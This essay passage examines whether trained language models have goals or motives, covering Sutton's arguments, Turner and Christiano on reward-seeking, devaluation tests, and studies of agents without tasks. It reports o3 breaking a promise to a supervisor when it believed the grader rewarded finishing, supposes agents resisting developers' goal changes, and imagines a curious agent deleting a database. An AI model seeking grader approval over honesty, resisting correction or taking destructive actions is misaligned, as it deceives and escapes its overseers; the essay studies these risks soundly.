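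Keeping records in context also changed how the agent explored. It looked up documentation less often, which is sensible if it had already read the relevant pages. But in the database tasks, it increasingly submitted answers without first running a query to check them. On the last task of one series, it skipped the query in all 16 attempts, while an agent that had learned nothing from earlier tasks always ran one. When Mirtaheri and colleagues also updated the weights, the agent went back to running queries and still made few unnecessary lookups. GRPO rewarded it for solving tasks, which gave it a reason to check its answers but not to learn anything about the database that the tasks did not require.

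## Whether a trained drive counts as motivation

If developers trained a language model on curiosity rewards until it looked into unfamiliar files and programs even when no task called for it, the model would have a drive to explore, in the sense of a lasting tendency from training. Whether that drive is a motive depends partly on what the word means. In a functional sense, an agent has a motive if it pursues an outcome and changes its behaviour when the outcome loses its value. In a fuller sense, it must also feel something, such as the interest and enjoyment that psychologists include in their definition of intrinsic motivation. Behavioural experiments can test for a motive in the functional sense but cannot establish whether a model enjoys anything.

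### Does a language model have goals?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, denies that language models have goals. He argued this in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who published it as *Richard Sutton*.

1. A system has a goal only if it acts to change the world and some results count as better than others.
2. Language models learn to predict text, and predicting text changes nothing in the world.
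3. In ordinary use, nothing tells a model whether it has said the right thing.
4. Language models therefore have no goals.

The requirement to change the world is too strict. Someone solving a chess problem in their head has a goal, although nothing outside their head will change. Sutton seems to accept such exceptions. He told Patel that a model working on mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof.

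The claim about prediction is true of pretraining. As Sutton put it, "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." Patel replied in a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast that imitation is reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. That reply is weak, because the next token in a training text stays the same whatever the model predicts. RLVR is a better answer to Sutton, because the model's own tokens become part of the context it must respond to and affect its reward. In training on agent tasks, the model's commands can also change its environment, for example by deleting a file or repairing a program.

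Sutton's own work supports this answer. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) suggest that language models may already have begun to move from human data to learning from experience. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof-checking program.

The lack of feedback in ordinary use matters for learning, but an agent can have a goal without finding out whether it succeeded. Someone who writes to a lost friend wants the letter to arrive, even if they never learn whether it did. Sutton also told Patel that language models do not change when something unexpected happens. GPT-6 Astra's play in ARC-AGI-3 counts against this, because the model corrected its programs when their predictions failed.

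So Sutton's argument works fairly well against a model fresh from pretraining and poorly against one trained as an agent. Even a trained agent may pursue its goal imperfectly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent on a grid whose behaviour held up when the researchers rearranged the grid without making the task harder, but irrelevant objects that looked like goals still affected it.

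These are also goals that someone else assigned. Sutton told Patel that part of an agent's reward should be for understanding its environment better, as a sort of intrinsic motivation.

### Does motivation require something to lose?

In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that are made of soft, easily damaged materials and regulate their own condition, as living bodies do. They thought such machines might come to care about what they do. An argument that goes beyond their proposal is that a machine must be vulnerable in order to care.

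1. An agent has motives only if things can go well or badly for it.
2. Things can go well or badly only for something that has to keep itself in existence, such as a living body.
3. A language model does not have to keep itself in existence, and a wrong answer does it no harm.
4. Language models therefore have no motives.

Motives are plausibly linked to things going well or badly for whoever has them, at least for motives in the fuller sense. The link is less obvious for motives in the functional sense, because a chess program pursues checkmate whether or not losing is bad for it.

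Tying motivation to survival is harder to defend. When Gareth Wild set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park, failing would have been bad for him only because he wanted to succeed. People's disappointment at such failures may well depend on feelings that evolved to protect a body, but that does not show that feelings or motives can arise only that way. The survival argument also fits hunger much better than curiosity, which often meets no obvious bodily need.

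The claim that a model has nothing to lose is mostly right today. Developers can retrain or retire a model, but it is unclear whether this harms it, especially when identical copies continue to run. An engineer could easily change this by giving an agent a simulated battery and deleting the agent when the battery runs out. Keramati and Gutkin's equations for hunger and thirst would then apply to the battery. If the agent then has something to lose, the argument does not rule out motives in software. Anyone who objects that the battery is only a number is requiring a physical or living body, and needs to explain why the material matters.

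### Can a reward chosen by designers give an agent a motive of its own?

Another argument concerns who chose the reward.

1. A motive is not an agent's own if someone else gave it to the agent for their own purposes.
2. Developers choose a model's rewards for their own purposes.
3. A trained model's motives come from those rewards.
4. A trained model therefore has no motives of its own.

The usual reply is that people's motives are their own even though natural selection shaped their basic rewards. A critic can accept this and still argue that a trained drive isn't the model's own, because an AI company, unlike natural selection, has purposes.

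Border collies are a better counterexample. Farmers bred them to herd sheep, yet a collie that circles a group of children in a park seems to want to herd them, and nobody would say that the farmer wants this. Breeding explains why the collie has the motive, but it doesn't determine whose motive it is. It seems to matter more whether the motive guides the animal's own choices and persists when it no longer serves the breeder.

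A language model may lack the feelings that a collie has. That is a good reason to doubt that the model is motivated, but it doesn't depend on who chose the reward.

Developers choose rewards for their own purposes, but they do not always know what a reward will encourage. In RLHF, for example, they may be surprised by which outputs the reward model scores highly. The claim that a model's motives come from its rewards could mean that rewards help shape what the model pursues, which is certainly true, or that the model pursues the reward itself, which need not be true.

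### Reward and what a trained agent pursues

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) describes a robot that puts rubbish in a bin. Each time it succeeds, a person presses a button that delivers a reward. The reward strengthens whatever in the robot's network led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot has never acted in order to get the button pressed, training has not strengthened that aim. It may later learn what the button does and still have no reason to press it.

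Turner also argues that selecting agents for high reward does not guarantee that they want reward. If reward is given only when rubbish goes into the bin, a robot that wants a clean room does as well in training as one that wants the reward. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected for reproduction but did not produce people whose main aim is to have as many descendants as possible.

Some agents have learned to pursue something other than what earned the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game, but that learned to run to the right instead. An agent trained with a curiosity reward could go wrong in the same way. If every new room in training were brightly lit, it might learn to seek bright light and ignore a dark room it had never seen.

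In the comments on Turner's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that training will tend to favour a capable agent that aims at reward. Suppose one of the automated tests that check a model's code contains a mistake. A model that aims to write good code will fail that test, while one that aims at reward will write whatever passes. Over many such tasks, aiming at reward earns a slightly higher score, so training strengthens that aim.

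Steven Byrnes replies there that an agent may come to want the task done before it meets any such cases. If it understands its situation well enough, it may then avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Christiano answers that this depends on an almost perfect match between the reward and the task, which is rare in real training.

Turner limits the claim to a family of algorithms that includes PPO, and notes that the essay does not analyse agents that begin as pretrained language models. This gap is important because a language model's pretraining text includes discussion of rewards, graders and AI training. The model can therefore have thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning begins, and training could strengthen them. Turner's essay is convincing in its argument that an agent need not pursue its reward, but it is much less convincing as a case that a language model will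 not do so.

### Drive or habit?

Animal psychologists have a test for whether an animal acts to get an outcome or only from habit. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then put some of the rats off the pellets by pairing them with an injection that caused sickness. When they returned the rats to the lever, they delivered no pellets, so the rats could not learn anything new from pressing it. The rats that had been put off the pellets pressed less than those that still liked them, so they had evidently been pressing to get sugar.

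In this devaluation test, Adams found that rats trained with 500 rewarded presses instead of 100 went on pressing after the pellets became repulsive, because pressing had become a habit. An animal can also fail the test because it wants something other than the devalued reward. John Parkinson's rats worked for a cue that had been paired with sugar, even after the sugar had lost its appeal.

A language model can pass the test even though its weights are fixed. By design, the rats cannot learn anything new about the lever during the test, which measures whether they use what they already know about the pellets. A model can read that an outcome is now worthless and change its behaviour at once. The Super Mario agent that kept exploring after its training stopped probably could not do this, because nothing on its screen could show that new places were no longer worth finding. Its exploring is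 therefore best described as a habit.

When a coding agent opens unfamiliar files while fixing a bug, one could devalue the fix and the information in the files separately. The user could devalue the fix by saying that the bug no longer matters but leaving the session running. Giving the agent an accurate summary of everything in the files could devalue the information.

| If the bug no longer matters | If the agent knows what the files contain | Likely explanation |
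|---|---|---|
| Stops opening files | Stops opening files | It was exploring to fix the bug |
| Continues | Stops opening files | It was exploring to find out what was there |
| Continues | Continues | It was exploring from habit |

An agent that continued after the bug no longer mattered, but stopped once it knew the contents, would have something close to intrinsic motivation in the functional sense. However, the test could miss this motivation in a model trained to follow instructions, because the model may take the news about the bug as a request to stop.

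Højmark and colleagues avoid a similar problem by changing what a model believes without telling it anything during the test. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, ran the study with OpenAI.

1. The researchers write thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the automatic grader that scores a model in training rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
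2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
3. They give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

In one task, the model could finish the work only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor. The researchers tested early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The table gives the share of test runs in which the model broke its promise.

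| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The behaviour of the late version of o3 depended heavily on what it predicted would earn a reward, which is hard to explain as habit. More training made o3 more sensitive to the outcome, unlike Adams's rats, which became less sensitive. This supports Christiano's side of his argument with Turner, at least for models without safety training.

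The researchers changed which action would earn the grader's approval but not the value of that approval, so this is not quite a devaluation test. They also did not try to distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to its weights.

The same method could test why a model explores. One copy would learn that graders reward exploring, and the other that graders penalise it while users are indifferent. If both copies still explored equally, expected reward would not explain the behaviour. Researchers could then test whether the copies stopped exploring when they already knew what they would find.

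### What models report about their motivation

It would be much simpler to ask a model how motivated it is. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), Nahum, Sklar and colleagues asked five models to rate their motivation for 1,305 small tasks from 0 to 100. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral, all much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

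The ratings were consistent. When a model rated the same task twice, the two ratings had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The type of task accounted for 68% of the variation in ratings. Models gave high ratings to explaining code, for example, and low ones to counting from 1 to a billion.

The ratings also predicted which tasks the models chose. In separate sessions, the researchers offered a model two tasks and told it to pick one and do it. When a model picked the same task both times, it had rated that task about 12 points higher on average than the other. The researchers stopped the model once it had chosen, so this part of the study did not measure whether it would persist with the task.

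When models carried out tasks, their earlier ratings correlated at 0.33 with the quality of the work and 0.31 with apparent effort, both judged by another language model. These correlations are modest, and ability may explain part of them. The researchers included tasks that a model cannot do or should refuse, and models often explained low ratings by calling a task illegal or unethical. A model could rate such a task low and do it badly without lacking motivation.

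Nahum and colleagues then added a sentence before the task to raise or lower motivation. Some versions promised $1,000 for success, and others said effort would make no difference. Promises and threats raised the ratings and made models more likely to choose a task, but had mixed effects on their performance. Discouraging sentences lowered the ratings, the effort and the quality of the work. The model may simply have been following instructions, since one of these sentences told it there was "no point in trying hard".

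The main objection is that models have learned from human writing how people talk about motivation. Two details of the study support it. Models reacted to a promise of money they could not spend, and they reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they cannot do. The researchers also asked 162 people how motivated a typical person would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with these answers and at 0.39 with people's estimates of how motivated an AI would be.

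The models' ratings of tasks predicted their choices in separate sessions, which is good evidence that something consistent guides those choices. The experiment is weak evidence that the models want anything in the way people do, because a model that has learned which tasks people enjoy could use that knowledge both to rate a task and to choose one.

Researchers could test whether a model will give up points to do a task it prefers. For example, they could let it choose between an interesting puzzle and a dull one that earns more points, and measure how many points it gives up. They could also pretrain a small model on text that doesn't describe what people find interesting. If the model still had stable preferences between tasks, imitation of human talk would be a poor explanation for them.

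### Agents without a task

Another approach is to give an agent no task and watch what it does. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each, for ten rounds per run. Each agent could store notes and write to a human operator, and after each round the program restarted it with its own last message. Szeider sorted the runs into three kinds.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
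|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one run, o3 worked on how ants follow scent trails to food, invented a version in which trails could also repel, worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a simulation it had no way to run. In another, Gemini wrongly predicted its first action in the next round and described feeling a strong pull to reread its notes about itself.

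The agents had no task, but the prompt described each one as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. The program also kept restarting each agent, so doing nothing was hardly an option. The similarity between runs of the same model is less surprising because Szeider used settings that leave little to chance in the choice of words. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and model design rather than to self-awareness.

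The o3 run would suit a devaluation test. The operator could tell the agent that someone had published the same algorithm years ago. An agent that wanted to discover something new should lose interest, while one that was only continuing a typical research project might keep writing code.

Agents do less when they are given less encouragement. *Read and Ignore* (2026) placed ten models in public service settings with records to look at and no assigned task. The agent read records beyond the introductory files in 96.9% of open-ended runs, but it produced something or set itself a task in only 18.7%. Agents given an explicit task produced more and read less.

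The agents' reading of the records is some of the best evidence that current models explore when nothing requires it. But they may have been looking for something to do rather than reading out of curiosity. In 32.4% of the runs with records, the agent said it needed an instruction, compared with 1.2% in a bare setting without records.

Longer-running agents also start little on their own. Those in *OpenLife* (2026) at first did almost nothing except react to events, and their self-initiated activity stayed low. The developers attributed this partly to software that could not yet support long self-directed work, and partly to a world where agents had almost no way to earn money. They removed instructions that discouraged autonomy and later introduced an income of $15 a day.

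When an agent sets its own tasks, the cause may be the program around the model. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that an earlier agent proposed its own tasks because its designers had built in a step for proposing them.

### Would such drives be desirable?

Silver and Sutton argue that agents should learn mainly from their own experience, because human writing cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made. They want rewards to come from measured results instead of an expert's opinion of what will work. For example, a user could ask an agent to improve their fitness, and a network would turn heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. The network would adjust over time according to how satisfied the user was.

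They accept that such agents would give people fewer chances to intervene and might be harder to understand, but they also expect some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that people are unhappy and change its behaviour, and people could correct a bad reward gradually. Experiments in the physical world take time, which would slow any runaway improvement.

Gradual correction works only if people notice the problem and the agent accepts the change. The o3 results suggest that people might not notice, since a model that aims at approval has an incentive to look good. The agent might not accept the change either. Turner's rubbish robot avoids pressing its own reward button because doing so would change what it pursues. Turner finds this reassuring, but the same reasoning could lead an agent to resist its developers' attempts to change its goals.

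In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued against building agents of this kind. They proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, but would have no goals and take no actions in the world. It could help human scientists, or check a separate agent's plans and block those likely to cause harm.

A system that never acts cannot run experiments to decide between its explanations, so people would have to run them, which is slower. Someone could also turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out its answer. The proposal therefore depends on controlling how people use the system as well as on how they build it.

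Curiosity has its own risk, because an agent often learns most from doing what nobody has tried. A curious agent in an Atari game jumps over skulls, but one in a company's computer system could delete a database to see what happens. Developers can reduce the risk by letting the agent explore only a copy of the system, or by requiring approval for actions it cannot undo.

For assigned work, there is little reason to accept even a reduced risk from giving a model a standing drive to explore. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that a model can explore well without one. The case for a drive is stronger in research, where someone has to decide which questions are worth asking. Even there, a model could propose questions and leave people to choose which to pursue.
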